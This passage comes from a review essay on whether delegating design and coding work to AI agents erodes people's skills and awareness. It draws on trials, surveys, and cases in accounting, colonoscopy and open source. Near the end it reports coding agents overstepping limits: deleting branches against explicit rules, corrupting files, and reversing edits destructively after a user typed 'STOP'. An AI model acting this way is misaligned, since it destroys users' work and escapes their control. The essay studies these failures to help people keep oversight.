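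The researchers excluded six people who strayed from the steps or typed too much, leaving 14. With the aware partner, these designers spoke to the AI about 27 times, compared to 21 with the other version, and took 10 seconds per turn instead of 14. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as more fluent communication, though they note that more conversation does not always mean more progress. One designer spent many turns arguing with the AI about who the product was for.

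In interviews, six designers implied that the aware partner relieved them of managing the process, for example by suggesting what to consider next. Deciding what to consider next is part of designing, though, and may also help designers keep track of a project. Most designers still wanted to know more about the AI, such as when it was about to speak and what its statements were based on.

The experiment supports giving AI more information about a designer's work, as a shared canvas might do. It did not measure the quality of the concepts, what the designers understood or what they could do alone, so it is not evidence for or against deskilling.

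The user trial by Pradas-Gómez and colleagues comes closer to delegating real engineering work, but it had only two participants. Both were engineers at GKN Aerospace, and both used the company's agent on the same load data, whose format, units and names had changed. They also had a new instruction to multiply certain forces by 1.04. Overlooking the changed units or the multiplier would have produced wrong numbers without an error message.

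The first engineer, who had worked with agents before, asked for a plan. The agent listed all four changes in a seven-step plan, which the engineer approved. The engineer then inspected the script and results after the agent had finished. The second engineer, who was new to agents, asked for one step at a time and checked each result before continuing. Both engineers got identical results.

Pradas-Gómez and colleagues see the second engineer's approach as evidence that engineers can supervise and learn at the same time, because this engineer came to understand the task along the way. They expect agents to take over the skill of working with file formats and tools, but say engineers must keep the ability to judge whether a result makes physical sense. The distinction is sensible, although engineers may develop some of that judgement by handling data themselves.

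The trial can't support much more than that, and the researchers call it illustrative. Unlike the students in the web-game trial, the two engineers were not tested on what they had learned, and the agent made no mistakes for them to catch. The engineers also differed in their experience with agents and their way of working, so even a clear difference in learning would have been hard to explain. Usefully, the trial does show that the same agent can work under both styles of supervision. A company could now randomly assign a larger group of engineers to the two styles and compare what they learn.

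### Working without AI afterwards

*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) did remove the AI and then test people without it, but the tasks were word puzzles and brief idea generation. In one experiment, 460 people thought of unusual uses for everyday objects, such as a tire or a shoe. For the first three objects, some saw seven ideas from GPT-4o, others saw seven strategies for generating ideas, and a third group had no help. After playing the game Snake for a minute, everyone worked on a new object without help.

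A model trained on human ratings of originality scored the ideas of people who had earlier seen strategies as less original than those of people who had never had help. The strategy group's ideas were also more alike. People who had seen ready-made ideas did not differ significantly from the group without help on either measure. All three groups produced about the same number of ideas.

In the second experiment, 640 people looked for a word that connects three others. For "shelf", "log" and "worm", the answer is "book". GPT-4o gave some participants the answer. It gave others a set of associated words and encouraged them to make the connection themselves. When everyone later worked alone, the group that had received guidance scored 10.6 percentage points lower than the group without AI. The group that had received answers did not differ significantly from the group without AI.

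In the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, only the guidance did measurable harm. This supports a narrower conclusion than their warning that AI help may hinder later creative work. It also fits poorly with the common view that hints protect skills and answers erode them. In the fraction trial by Liu and colleagues, people who asked for hints did well afterwards, but they had chosen hints themselves. Kumar and colleagues assigned the guidance at random, which makes their comparison fairer.

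Still, the coaching was poor: participants received a fixed block of text, could not ask questions, and had to read it within a minute or two while doing the task. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the extra reading may have tired them. The results don't rule out having an agent teach the booking team's junior developer, but a generic checklist on every screen might be worse than no coaching.

Only this outcome of the three bears on deskilling, and the evidence is indirect. Each experiment took only about ten minutes, so the lower scores are more likely to reflect tiredness, distraction or a habit picked up during the earlier rounds than a lost ability. Thinking of uses for a shoe is a small part of design, which also involves finding out what people need and noticing when an idea won't work for them.

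None of these experiments tested practising designers before and after months of work with AI. Researchers could adapt the avatar experiment for this purpose. They would give designers a brief, an example and 20 minutes with pencil and paper, then repeat the exercise with a new brief a year later. They would then compare designers who had delegated their early sketches with those who had kept drawing. They would need to judge the quality of the ideas as well as their variety, because a designer can produce many different ideas that are all unsuitable for the intended user.

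## What designers and developers report

Most of the experiments described so far lasted less than an hour. Surveys and interviews reach people who have delegated real work for months, but they depend on what those people notice about themselves and are willing to tell a researcher.

### Interface designers

Shukla and colleagues collected more than 120 articles that interface designers had published over three years on sites such as Medium, along with 62 posts and 1,575 comments from interface design forums on Reddit. Four researchers sorted the material by topic, starting from a list that included changing job roles and the limitations of AI, and adding topics as they read.

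Many of the designers expected AI to save them time on routine work. One asked ChatGPT for three user flows, then asked for a detailed version of the best one with error states. Others used AI as a "second brain" to generate ideas. Most thought people would still have to judge the results, and one warned that a designer who defends a decision with "because AI said so!" will lose the argument.

Shukla and colleagues report that designers also worried about relying too much on AI and losing important design skills, but none of the posts they quote describes a skill someone has lost. The researchers add their own argument, based on Bainbridge's. For example, they suggest that designers who get a prototype in seconds will miss the pauses in which people often solve a problem without consciously working on it. This prediction is reasonable, but the posts do not test it.

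The researchers could not question the writers, and they accept that AI may have written some of the posts. A designer who publishes articles to attract clients has little reason to admit that their skills are slipping. The posts were written before Figma opened its files to agents, so they are mostly about chat assistants and features inside design programs.

One interface designer interviewed for *The Values of Value in AI Adoption* (2026) felt they were losing their "core skills" and called using AI a gamble, while another thought it had made them ten times better. A junior designer wondered which "muscles" were going unused. *AI Tool Adoption and Loyalty among Product, Industrial, and UX/UI Designers* (2026) cites a study of 20 expert industrial designers, who felt pressure to work faster and saw a risk of handing small decisions to AI. The ten-minute slot hold in the hospital booking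 service is one such decision.

Mehta, who has worked as a designer at several companies, writes in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Tools on Design Thinking and Skills* that some colleagues struggled to explain what was wrong with an AI-generated layout, though they would have spotted the same fault immediately in their own work. Mehta takes this as a sign of weakened perception. But Oertel and colleagues found that people catch more errors in programs they wrote themselves, even within one session, so Mehta's colleagues may have lost no skill and struggled only because the layout was unfamiliar. Mehta gives no figures that would help decide between the two explanations.

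### Anthropic's study of its own staff

Anthropic (2025) studied how its own employees use its coding agent. In August 2025, it surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 records of work with the agent. The employees' answers were not anonymous. The company acknowledges that they may have exaggerated the benefits, and that people with strong opinions about Claude were probably more likely to take part.

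Staff estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work. They preferred to hand over tasks that were easy to check, self-contained, unimportant or boring. Most kept design decisions and matters of taste for themselves, though they were already reconsidering which tasks to keep. Between February and August 2025, the share of coding-agent sessions that involved designing or planning code rose from 1% to 10%.

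Anthropic's staff had some choice about which work to keep, whereas Bainbridge's operators were left with whatever engineers could not automate. That choice should protect the skills staff value most, but it protects other skills less well because boring work can also be good practice. Debugging was the most common daily use of Claude, and Shen and Tamkin found that people who learned a library with AI did especially badly on questions about debugging.

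One engineer said that people who track down a difficult fault by hand read a lot of code that turns out to be irrelevant, and build up a picture of the system as they read. They lose this when Claude goes straight to the fault. Another engineer used to answer teammates' questions from memory but now had to ask the AI.

Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision" in which using Claude well requires supervising it, but supervising it requires coding skills that may fade as people use it. A security engineer said Claude had made a clever proposal that was dangerous in a way only someone with experience would recognise. One interviewee worried less about being unable to work alone than about being unable to use Claude safely.

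Other staff were relaxed about losing skills. One was certain that their skills were fading but expected to get them back if they ever needed them. Another said they had lost only minor skills, such as making charts, and could still write critical code. Both could be right, but nobody tested their skills.

It is also unclear how many people shared these worries. None of the 24 questions in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the questionnaire behind the study, is about whether people's skills had improved or declined. The concerns about skill therefore come from the interviews, for which the company gives no counts. The question about productivity offered one answer for getting less done and six for getting more done, which may have encouraged favourable replies.

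### How developers supervise coding agents

In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers each work with an agent for about 40 minutes on a task from their own projects, then had them draw a diagram of how they supervised the agent. The researchers started from Sheridan's model, which divides the supervision of machines such as autopilots into planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. The developers' diagrams led the researchers to seven stages instead.

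Park and colleagues then looked for the same stages in 102 Reddit threads from the summer of 2026. The last column of this table shows how many passages they found in the first 30 threads.

| Stage | What the developer does | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Writes down the goal, limits and approach | 204 |
| Monitor | Watches the agent work | 73 |
| Wait | Does something else while it works | 74 |
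| Review | Checks the finished work | 366 |
| Teach | Tells the agent what to correct | 127 |
| Manual fix | Corrects the work personally | 40 |
| Update assets | Records lessons in files for the agent | 230 |

These figures show what people write about, which may differ from how they spend their time. The researchers also chose the threads with the most passages about supervision, so the contributors probably think about supervision more than most developers do. Manual fixing, which gives developers the most direct practice, still came up least.

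Sheridan's model has no equivalent to waiting for an agent to finish. Some developers used the time to supervise another agent, and one watched YouTube. Bainbridge doubted that people could pay attention to a quiet display for long, but these developers were not looking at one at all. They might lose little if they review the result carefully, although they then have to understand everything at once.

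The change to learning may matter more. In Sheridan's model, supervisors use what they learn from each job to plan the next one better. Park and colleagues found that developers put some of these lessons into instruction files. If the booking team writes "an appointment can have several parts" in such a file, the agent may avoid repeating its mistake. The senior developer could still forget the lesson, and a new colleague may never read the file. Writing the lesson down may help the writer remember it, though.

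Developers also had to keep the agent's work in line with their intentions and quality standards, and to keep understanding code they had not written. Some read the code and questioned the agent while it was working. Others wrote the difficult architectural parts themselves, or gave the agent an outline of the program so that they would already know its structure. These developers treated understanding the code as a separate task, whereas they had previously come to understand it by writing it.

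### Approving code without fully understanding it

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Half agreed that, to avoid a lengthy rewrite, they sometimes accepted code without fully understanding it, and 46% feared being blamed for code that they only partly understood or that no longer seemed like their own.

Although 83% of respondents said agents had reduced their workload, many found supervising them demanding. Respondents rated how demanding ten supervision activities were, and 59% rated understanding and reviewing code they had not written as very or extremely demanding. Those who had more trouble monitoring an agent while doing other work, or dealing with its interruptions and approval requests, were somewhat more likely to approve code they did not fully understand.

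These links are weak, with correlations of about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect relationship. The other eight activities, including reviewing unfamiliar code, showed no clear link. Demanding supervision may lead people to approve code too easily, or approving a lot of code without understanding it may make the next change harder to follow. Wu and colleagues leave the direction open. They also discarded 380 of 583 submissions, including duplicates, suspiciously fast responses and some from bots.

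More encouragingly, about half of the survey's respondents said they worked without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. Developers evidently know that delegation can weaken their understanding and skills, and some choose not to delegate for that reason.

*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) uses the term "comprehension debt" for code that a team knowingly accepts before anyone can explain it. One developer described giving a bug back to the AI because people could not understand the code, then running tests to check that everything still worked. This may keep a project going for a long time. But in the booking service, the agent's tests repeat its mistake about appointments, so they would pass. Nobody on the team would understand the code well enough to notice the mistake.

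*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, conducted to help design an agent that adjusts how often it consults its user. Twelve were concerned about their own understanding of the codebase eroding. Only subtle bugs that pass review worried more of them. With so few respondents, the share among similar developers could plausibly be anywhere from a third to over three quarters, and those who named the concern had not necessarily experienced it.

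In a larger survey, reported in *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64% of respondents identified skill degradation as a challenge of AI-assisted development, and 64% identified reduced understanding of generated code. The paper notes that these answers do not establish a measurable change in ability. Some respondents may have noticed a decline in themselves, while others may have been thinking of junior colleagues or of articles they had read.

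In interviews for the same study, 19 of 20 people said they developed their own understanding before delegating unfamiliar work, and 15 of them did so by asking AI for explanations. These explanations may help less than they seem to. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), which collects practitioners' views on losing track of their systems, includes a warning that a plausible explanation from AI does not necessarily leave a person with lasting understanding.

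### Reports of learning more

Other developers say they are learning faster than ever. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026) asked Microsoft developers whether AI let them do anything at work they could not do before. Of the 331 answers they analysed, 45% were mainly about doing familiar work faster, 37% about work that had been out of reach, and 12% about new kinds of work, such as directing agents.

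About a third of the answers mentioned faster learning or comprehension. One developer could get to know a new codebase in 30 minutes instead of several days. Another had AI set a series of learning steps and challenges. A developer who used to work only on servers could now build a whole feature, from the database to the screen.

The question invited people to describe gains, so the answers cannot show whether gains are more common than losses. Only 355 of the 4,000 developers invited responded, and those who had benefited may have been more likely to reply. But many answers are specific, and it would be wrong to dismiss them for being positive while accepting interviewees' worries about decline.

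These reports can be consistent with the trials in which people learned less with AI, because the alternative to using AI was different. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, everyone had to use the new library, with or without AI help. At work, people without AI often wouldn't attempt the task at all. Anthropic's staff estimated that 27% of their work with Claude would not otherwise have been done. A developer who builds a first web page with an agent may learn less than someone who builds one by hand, but more than someone who never tries. People who use AI could therefore learn less from each task but more over a year, because they attempt more tasks.

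Some of the new skills people describe are probably performance that depends on AI help. An Anthropic engineer who normally worked on servers built an interface that surprised the company's designers, and told them, "Claude did this - I just prompted it." Another said they could now "very capably" work on interfaces and databases, but this doesn't show how capable they would be without Claude. Choudhuri and colleagues similarly distinguish reach, which developers gain first, from understanding.

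They also warn of the "hollow orchestrator", someone who still has the job of approving work but can no longer judge it. The idea comes mainly from theory and their earlier research, but one of their Microsoft respondents expressed a related worry that they would miss more of the AI's mistakes as their knowledge of the field went stale.

### Fewer questions for colleagues

Employees at Anthropic had started taking their questions to Claude before asking one another. One employee said they asked far more questions than before, but that 80% to 90% of them went to Claude. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff came by less often, but thought the juniors got better answers and learned faster. About half of the staff reported no change in how their teams worked together.

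Ribeiro, Gama and Jackson (2026), in *A Preliminary Study on the Impact of AI*, heard similar accounts from 13 people at four software companies. They concluded that asking AI first was weakening mentoring and learning among colleagues. An intern saw a benefit in sparing experienced colleagues from basic questions. Some teams had also begun to bring AI into group discussions or write prompts together. The study is small, and the researchers recruited many participants through their own professional networks.

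People can also learn from answering basic questions. Suppose the booking team's junior developer wants to know why a slot hold lasts ten minutes. If the junior asks the senior developer, who has never heard of the limit, both learn about it and may mention it to the designer. If the junior asks an agent instead, it can give a correct answer in seconds, but the senior developer still won't know the limit exists. *At What Cost?* (2026) argues that teams may struggle to keep a shared understanding of their design decisions when each developer learns about the system through private conversations with AI.

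In an experiment reported in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave 248 knowledge workers short descriptions of work situations, some involving AI, and asked how likely they would be to seek a colleague's help afterwards. People said they would be less inclined to ask for help after working with AI, especially for brainstorming. They were more inclined to ask when the AI was used in a shared workspace where colleagues could see it.

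The researchers controlled the descriptions, so they can attribute the difference to AI more confidently than they could from interviews. But they measured intentions in imagined situations, and people may behave differently when they are stuck and a colleague is nearby. Usage records can show more directly whether teamwork has changed. If the brainstorming result holds at work, it matters for design because the hospital team's researcher would be most likely to mention the blood tests in an early conversation about ideas.

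### Why people may misjudge their own skill

People are good sources on what they do, what they find tiring and what they prefer. The booking team's designer can say when they last drew a user flow by hand, which is useful evidence about deskilling because it shows how much practice they get. It is much harder for them to judge whether they could still draw one as well as they could two years ago, because they would have to compare an ability they have not used recently with a memory of how good they were.

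Designers can easily miss a decline in their own skills. Mehta points out that AI makes work look polished, so colleagues and clients praise it whatever the designer contributed. The designer feels competent, sees no reason to practise, and may discover the loss only when the AI is unavailable or does a poor job.

People can also misjudge how fast they work. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which experienced open-source developers believed AI had sped them up, although they took 19% longer with it. The tools have improved since then, but the mistake is still instructive because developers can time their work and have no comparable way to check their skill.

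Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, found overconfidence in a small group of students and staff surveyed three times over six months. On the hardest of four maths problems, 48% gave the right answer, but belief in the answers was about 35 percentage points higher. Only people who had used ChatGPT were asked whether they believed their answer, so the two figures may cover slightly different groups. The study also had no comparison group without AI, and people overestimate themselves on hard problems anyway, so AI may not be the cause.

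People may also overestimate how much skill they have lost, though this error gets less attention. After months with an agent, working alone may feel painfully slow even to someone who does it as well as before. Liu and colleagues suggested a similar contrast effect to explain why people gave up more easily after using AI. A developer who cannot remember how a particular program works may describe this as losing their skills, even though they would understand the program again after an afternoon's reading.

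Improvement can be just as hard to notice. A designer who has reviewed hundreds of agent-made flows may have become better at spotting bad assumptions, but might not count this as a skill because they didn't draw anything. If a survey asked whether AI had damaged their abilities, they might well say yes.

In two of the programming experiments, participants' self-ratings roughly matched how well they understood their code, but they were rating a single program they had just finished. Surveys about deskilling ask people to judge a slow change in a general ability, usually when they have not recently tried working without an agent. Researchers could learn more from the same respondents by asking how often they still do each part of the work themselves, then having a sample of them complete a short brief without an agent.

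## Field measurements and case histories of skill loss

Events at work can sometimes show whether people have lost a skill, which surveys can't do. For example, a company may replace its software and discover what its staff can do without the old system, or a hospital may count how often its doctors find disease with the AI switched off. Little of this evidence comes from design, although designers were arguing about lost skills long before AI agents existed.

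### Computer-aided design

From the 1970s on, computer-aided design (CAD) moved engineering drawing from paper to screens. Mike Cooley, a design engineer and trade unionist at the British company Lucas Aerospace, warned in *Architect or Bee?* (1980) that CAD would change drawing offices the way mass production had changed workshops. He expected employers to break design into small tasks and make people keep pace with expensive machines. He thought designers would then lose practical knowledge that they could not easily put into words.

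This was mostly deskilling in Braverman's sense, a change in jobs more than in people's abilities. Researchers who studied drawing offices in the 1980s disputed it. Ian McLoughlin studied British companies and concluded that CAD did not automatically turn draughtsmen into machine operators and that much depended on how managers organised the work. In the United States, Harold Salzman found that companies still needed experienced designers because CAD could automate only part of their work.

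These studies describe the content of jobs, so they don't show a loss of skill or awareness. Many of the first CAD users had also learned at the drawing board, like the former manual operators in Bainbridge's plants. Early CAD mainly recorded what a designer had already decided. Designers using a drawing program in 1985 still decided what a part was for, whereas the hospital team's agent decided what an appointment was. Design survived CAD, but for these reasons that is only mildly reassuring about agents.

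Diane Bailey and Paul Leonardi spent years observing engineers at work for *Technology Choices* (2015) and found that structural engineers deliberately limited automation. They kept doing many calculations by hand, and had junior colleagues do the same, to understand how a building carried its loads. Engineers who designed computer chips automated much more of their work.

Bailey and Leonardi attribute the difference to the conditions of each occupation. A structural engineer is personally liable for a building and cannot load a full-size copy until it collapses, so the engineer's judgement is an important safeguard. Chip designers face faster competition and far more components than anyone could handle manually, and they can test a design in simulation. The engineers in the fieldwork protected a skill they believed was at risk, but the study does not measure what happens to engineers who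 stop calculating by hand.

### The accounting firm

The most detailed history of people losing a skill to software comes from an accounting firm in northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews with 16 people, 13 of them at the firm. The researchers had set out to study automation in general, but in the first interviews, in 2016, three experienced accountants said they were struggling with a task that software used to do for them.

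The task was to calculate how much value a client's buildings, vehicles and machines lose each year. National rules for company accounts differ from those for tax, and small mismatches between the two can build up for years until they are hard to trace. In 2008 the firm bought a program that produced a finished tax report after accountants entered each item's price and a calculation method.

The loss began because the program worked extremely well. The tax office had often queried the accountants' reports, and each query made someone think about the figures. Once the program removed the errors, queries became rare, and the accountants started sending reports off without examining them. When the tax office did ask something, one accountant pasted in the program's suggested answer.

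The firm had two safeguards. The program could show how it had calculated a figure, but the accountants rarely opened the explanation because they saw little practical use for it. One accountant also attended outside training and taught the others about changes in the rules. A colleague remembered not paying attention in these sessions because the software already handled the rules. Another accountant dismissed the idea of danger: "It worked!" For seven years the accountants never had to do the task without the software, so they had no reason to notice that they had lost the ability to do it.

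In 2015 managers moved the whole company to a single accounting system, which had no functions for this task. They did not realise how heavily the accountants had come to depend on the old program. The accountants went back to Excel spreadsheets and had to relearn the work by doing it. The colleague who had kept up with the rules disliked the decision and soon left, taking much of the remaining expertise. In an interview for iTnews' *AI and skillsets*, Rinta-Kahila said the change caused major problems for clients.

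Rinta-Kahila and colleagues compare the process to drinking coffee instead of sleeping. Coffee quickly relieves tiredness, which makes it easier to keep sleeping badly and then need more coffee. Similarly, the program relieved the accountants of a burdensome task. They paid less attention to the task and their skill declined. Returning to it would have been even more burdensome, which made the program more attractive. The researchers showed this model to other professional accountants, who found it relevant to their own work. Their response suggests the model is plausible, but it doesn't test whether each step causes the next.

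This case shows lost skill, but nobody tested the accountants in 2008 or 2015, so the evidence is limited to what they remembered and how much trouble they had afterwards. Some of that trouble may have come from the new system and the extra workload. Two of the accountants had also joined at about the time the program arrived and had never mastered the harder cases, so theirs was a case of never-skilling. The accountants also lost awareness, because they no longer followed where the figures came from, even though they were legally responsible for them.

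The program seldom made mistakes, so the firm suffered only when managers took it away. A design team could lose a particular agent to a price rise or a new company policy, even if it never has to work without any agent. An agent also makes mistakes while the team is still using it.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

Unlike the accounting case, medicine has counts from before and after doctors began using AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. The doctor still does the examination, so this involves much less delegation than handing work to an agent.

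Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using an AI system for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The doctors then did some examinations with AI and others without it. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports that the 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the system arrived and the three months after.

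The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), the true decline could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) collects the main objections to the colonoscopy study. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how many adenomas a doctor will find. The study did not report how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when they search for adenomas. The average number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly, although a fall would be expected if the doctors had become worse at seeing them.

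The fall was also puzzlingly fast. These doctors had years of experience and kept doing examinations without AI, so three months seems too short for them to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may have searched less actively. In a letter to the journal, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when AI was helping them. If doctors kept that habit when the AI was off, they would miss more adenomas without having lost any knowledge.

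Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer to call the change "skill reallocation" in their letter from the same exchange, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They suggest that doctors who rely on AI to spot growths may put more effort into other tasks, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. That may be worthwhile while the AI is on, but it doesn't help a patient whose doctor is working without AI.

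Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and that better studies must determine whether the effect is real. They also pointed out that if using AI makes doctors perform worse without it, a trial that compares the same doctors with and without AI will exaggerate the benefit. Trials of coding agents could have the same flaw when participants in the group without AI normally work with an agent.

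A later prospective trial did not find this effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that does not require laboratory confirmation of the type of growth. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

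| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better while they had the AI. Once they no longer had it, they did about as well as at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients. The experienced doctors hardly changed throughout. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the doctors to learn from the AI and keep their improvement, but the trial showed little sign of either lasting improvement or skill loss.

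The trial does not rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are roughly compatible with a fall from 28% to 23%, which would matter to patients. Three of the less experienced doctors did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase. The less experienced doctors might also have been expected to improve without AI, since their last examinations came on average about 17 months after their first. Because the trial had no group that never used AI, it could not detect whether AI held back some of that improvement.

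The two studies may have produced different results because the doctors had different expectations. Doctors in Poland switched between working with and without AI, while those in Norway knew it had been removed and may have searched harder. Neither research team tested this explanation. For now, the Polish study shows a possible loss of skill or vigilance, and the Norwegian trial shows neither.

### Programmers, lawyers and call-centre staff

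Competitive programming leaves unusually good records of skill. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users from 2018 to 2025 on Codeforces, a website where people practise programming and compete for ratings. The records do not show who used AI, so Yao inferred it from how people practised, assuming that AI users get more problems right first time, make fewer attempts and do less rapid debugging.

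After the release of ChatGPT, most users who did more of this AI-style practice improved slightly less. A typical difference between users (one standard deviation) was associated with a gain about 18 rating points smaller, or 6% of the average gain. Among users who had also qualified for major contests that ban AI, there was no clear difference in improvement. Among recent starters who reached the finals of a university contest, those who had moved further towards AI-style practice tended to be in teams that scored higher.

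Yao interprets the results to mean that some people let AI replace their practice while others use it to practise better, and that qualifying rounds without AI select the second group. This is reasonable, but strong programmers get more problems right first time with or without AI, so part of the second result may reflect talent. On the open site, people could also use AI during the rated contests, so the ratings are a doubtful measure of what they could do alone. The ratings don't show anyone losing a skill. At most, the records show slower learning in one group, which is weak evidence of never-skilling.

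Yao also describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues (2026) with practising patent lawyers. It comes closer to following professionals over time than any of the programming trials. AI improved the lawyers' drafts while they had it. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than the comparison group. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly. The experiment therefore shows no general loss of skill. Drafting a patent is closer to design than solving a contest problem is, because the lawyer has to decide what the invention consists of.

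The other result Yao cites comes from a call centre, where Brynjolfsson and colleagues had records of times when an AI assistant stopped working. During these outages, staff who had been using it still handled chats faster than before they had it, so they seem to have learned something from its suggestions. But they read and send each suggestion themselves, dozens of times a day, while someone who receives a finished booking service sees the agent's work far less closely.

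### Teamwork after GitHub Copilot

Designers also stay aware of a project by working on it with others, but developers in the last section's interviews said they now asked colleagues fewer questions. Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, looked for such changes in the public records of GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss code. Two of the five researchers worked for GitHub and its owner, Microsoft.

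In June 2022, GitHub began offering its coding assistant, Copilot, free to maintainers of its most important open-source projects, using a secret ranking to decide who qualified. Researchers compared developers just above the cut-off with those just below, who should have been similar apart from the offer, and followed both groups for two years. At that time, Copilot suggested code as people typed but could not carry out a project by itself.

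Among developers who qualified for free access, the share of recorded activity spent on coding rose by 5.4 percentage points, while the share spent on project management, such as discussing problems and reviewing other people's changes, fell by 10 points. They worked in projects with an average of 17 fewer people than the typical 22. They also tried more new projects and programming languages.

The direction of these changes is believable, and the researchers also found it with two other statistical methods, but the changes are too large to be believable. Free access raised the share of developers who ever used Copilot only from about 10% to 16%. To lower the average by 10 points on their own, those extra users would each have had to cut project management's share of their activity by about 160 points, which is impossible because it started at only 40%. Copilot users may also have changed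 how their colleagues worked, but some of the difference probably comes from the projects themselves. The records also leave out private work, where much of the Copilot use took place.

The Copilot data cannot show whether developers lost skill or awareness, because nobody asked them what they knew about their projects. The developers did less discussion and reviewing, which normally keep people informed about one another's work. Hoffmann and colleagues regard the shift as good news, since maintainers are overloaded with such work and prefer to write code. The shift could both relieve maintainers and leave them less informed. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reports that ordinary companies often changed little about how they organised work after adopting AI, so the open-source pattern may not be typical.

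### Losing track of what agents do

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes an operator who, unlike the Copilot users, could not read their own code. This person had no training in software engineering but ran a healthcare practice's software platform, which covered scheduling, payroll and help with note-taking. Claude-based agents wrote the code, and other agents reviewed it. The operator approved each plan, tried out the result in a private copy of the system and decided what went live.

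This worked well for things the operator could see, such as whether a page behaved properly. The failures were in things that only software could report on. Several monitors confirmed that backup steps had run, but not that the backup was usable. One audit stopped running without raising an alarm. A report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that had produced a result, so if 20 of 100 checks had failed to run and the other 80 had passed, it would have shown 100%. In the worst incident, a monitor classified a long-running job as failed and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's work.

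The operator learned from these incidents to recreate faults on purpose and see whether the tests would catch them, telling the researchers, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." The researchers found that the platform's checks covered 69 of 84 items from published security standards and rules. That is a respectable result for someone without training, but it does not prove that the platform is secure.

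No one lost a skill in this case, because the operator had never been able to program and gained some skill in supervising agents. The case does show poor situational awareness of a kind that is hard for the operator to notice. The operator was paying attention and reading the reports, but the reports were wrong. A single case, reconstructed from two interviews and six months of records, can't show how often this happens. But the platform is much like the hospital booking service, and the booking team would depend just as much on its agent's report that last night's backup had worked.

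Experienced developers lose track of agents too. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) uses public complaints about three coding agents, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini CLI, to reconstruct 30 episodes in which an agent did something its user had not expected or a control failed. No user reported noticing the problem before the action began. Nine noticed it during the action, five afterwards but before it had further effects, and 16 only after it had done damage.

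These figures sound worse than they are. People who stop an agent in time have little reason to complain, and Yan included only episodes with real consequences, so early catches were unlikely to appear. Yan also chose the best-documented reports and did all the coding alone. The episodes help show how people lost track, but Yan does not offer them as an estimate of how often this happens.

Only three episodes involved a control that failed even though the user had understood it correctly. In one, a user had written rules forbidding a Gemini agent to delete branches (separate lines of work on the same code). The program listed the rules as active, but the agent deleted a branch twice. In 17 episodes, the control worked as designed, but the user could not see what it covered. One person had put safety rules in a project folder, where they applied only if Claude Code opened a file in a particular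 way. The agent used another way and corrupted a file. By the time the person noticed days later, the damage had reached the backups.

Regaining control was also often difficult. One user typed "STOP" when an agent began making unrequested edits. The agent stopped editing, then reversed its changes with a command that can destroy unsaved work. After an unexpected shutdown and two restarts, another user found an old version of the session with a button to continue. The user didn't press it, because the agent might have repeated work that had already taken effect.

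These episodes show lost awareness but provide almost no evidence about skill. Yan's users were mostly experienced, and several could read logs or inspect the agent's source code to find out what had gone wrong. But they didn't know what the agent was able to do, and sometimes didn't know what it had already done. Some later stopped relying on written instructions and added checks they could inspect themselves.

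## Ways to keep people aware of an agent's work

The booking team can give an agent a one-page brief and wait for the finished service, or it can dictate every button and save itself little work. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman described ways of delegating between these extremes in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007). A manager may give a trusted colleague only a goal, but tell a newcomer which method to use and what to avoid. A delegation interface lets people vary their instructions to a machine in the same way.

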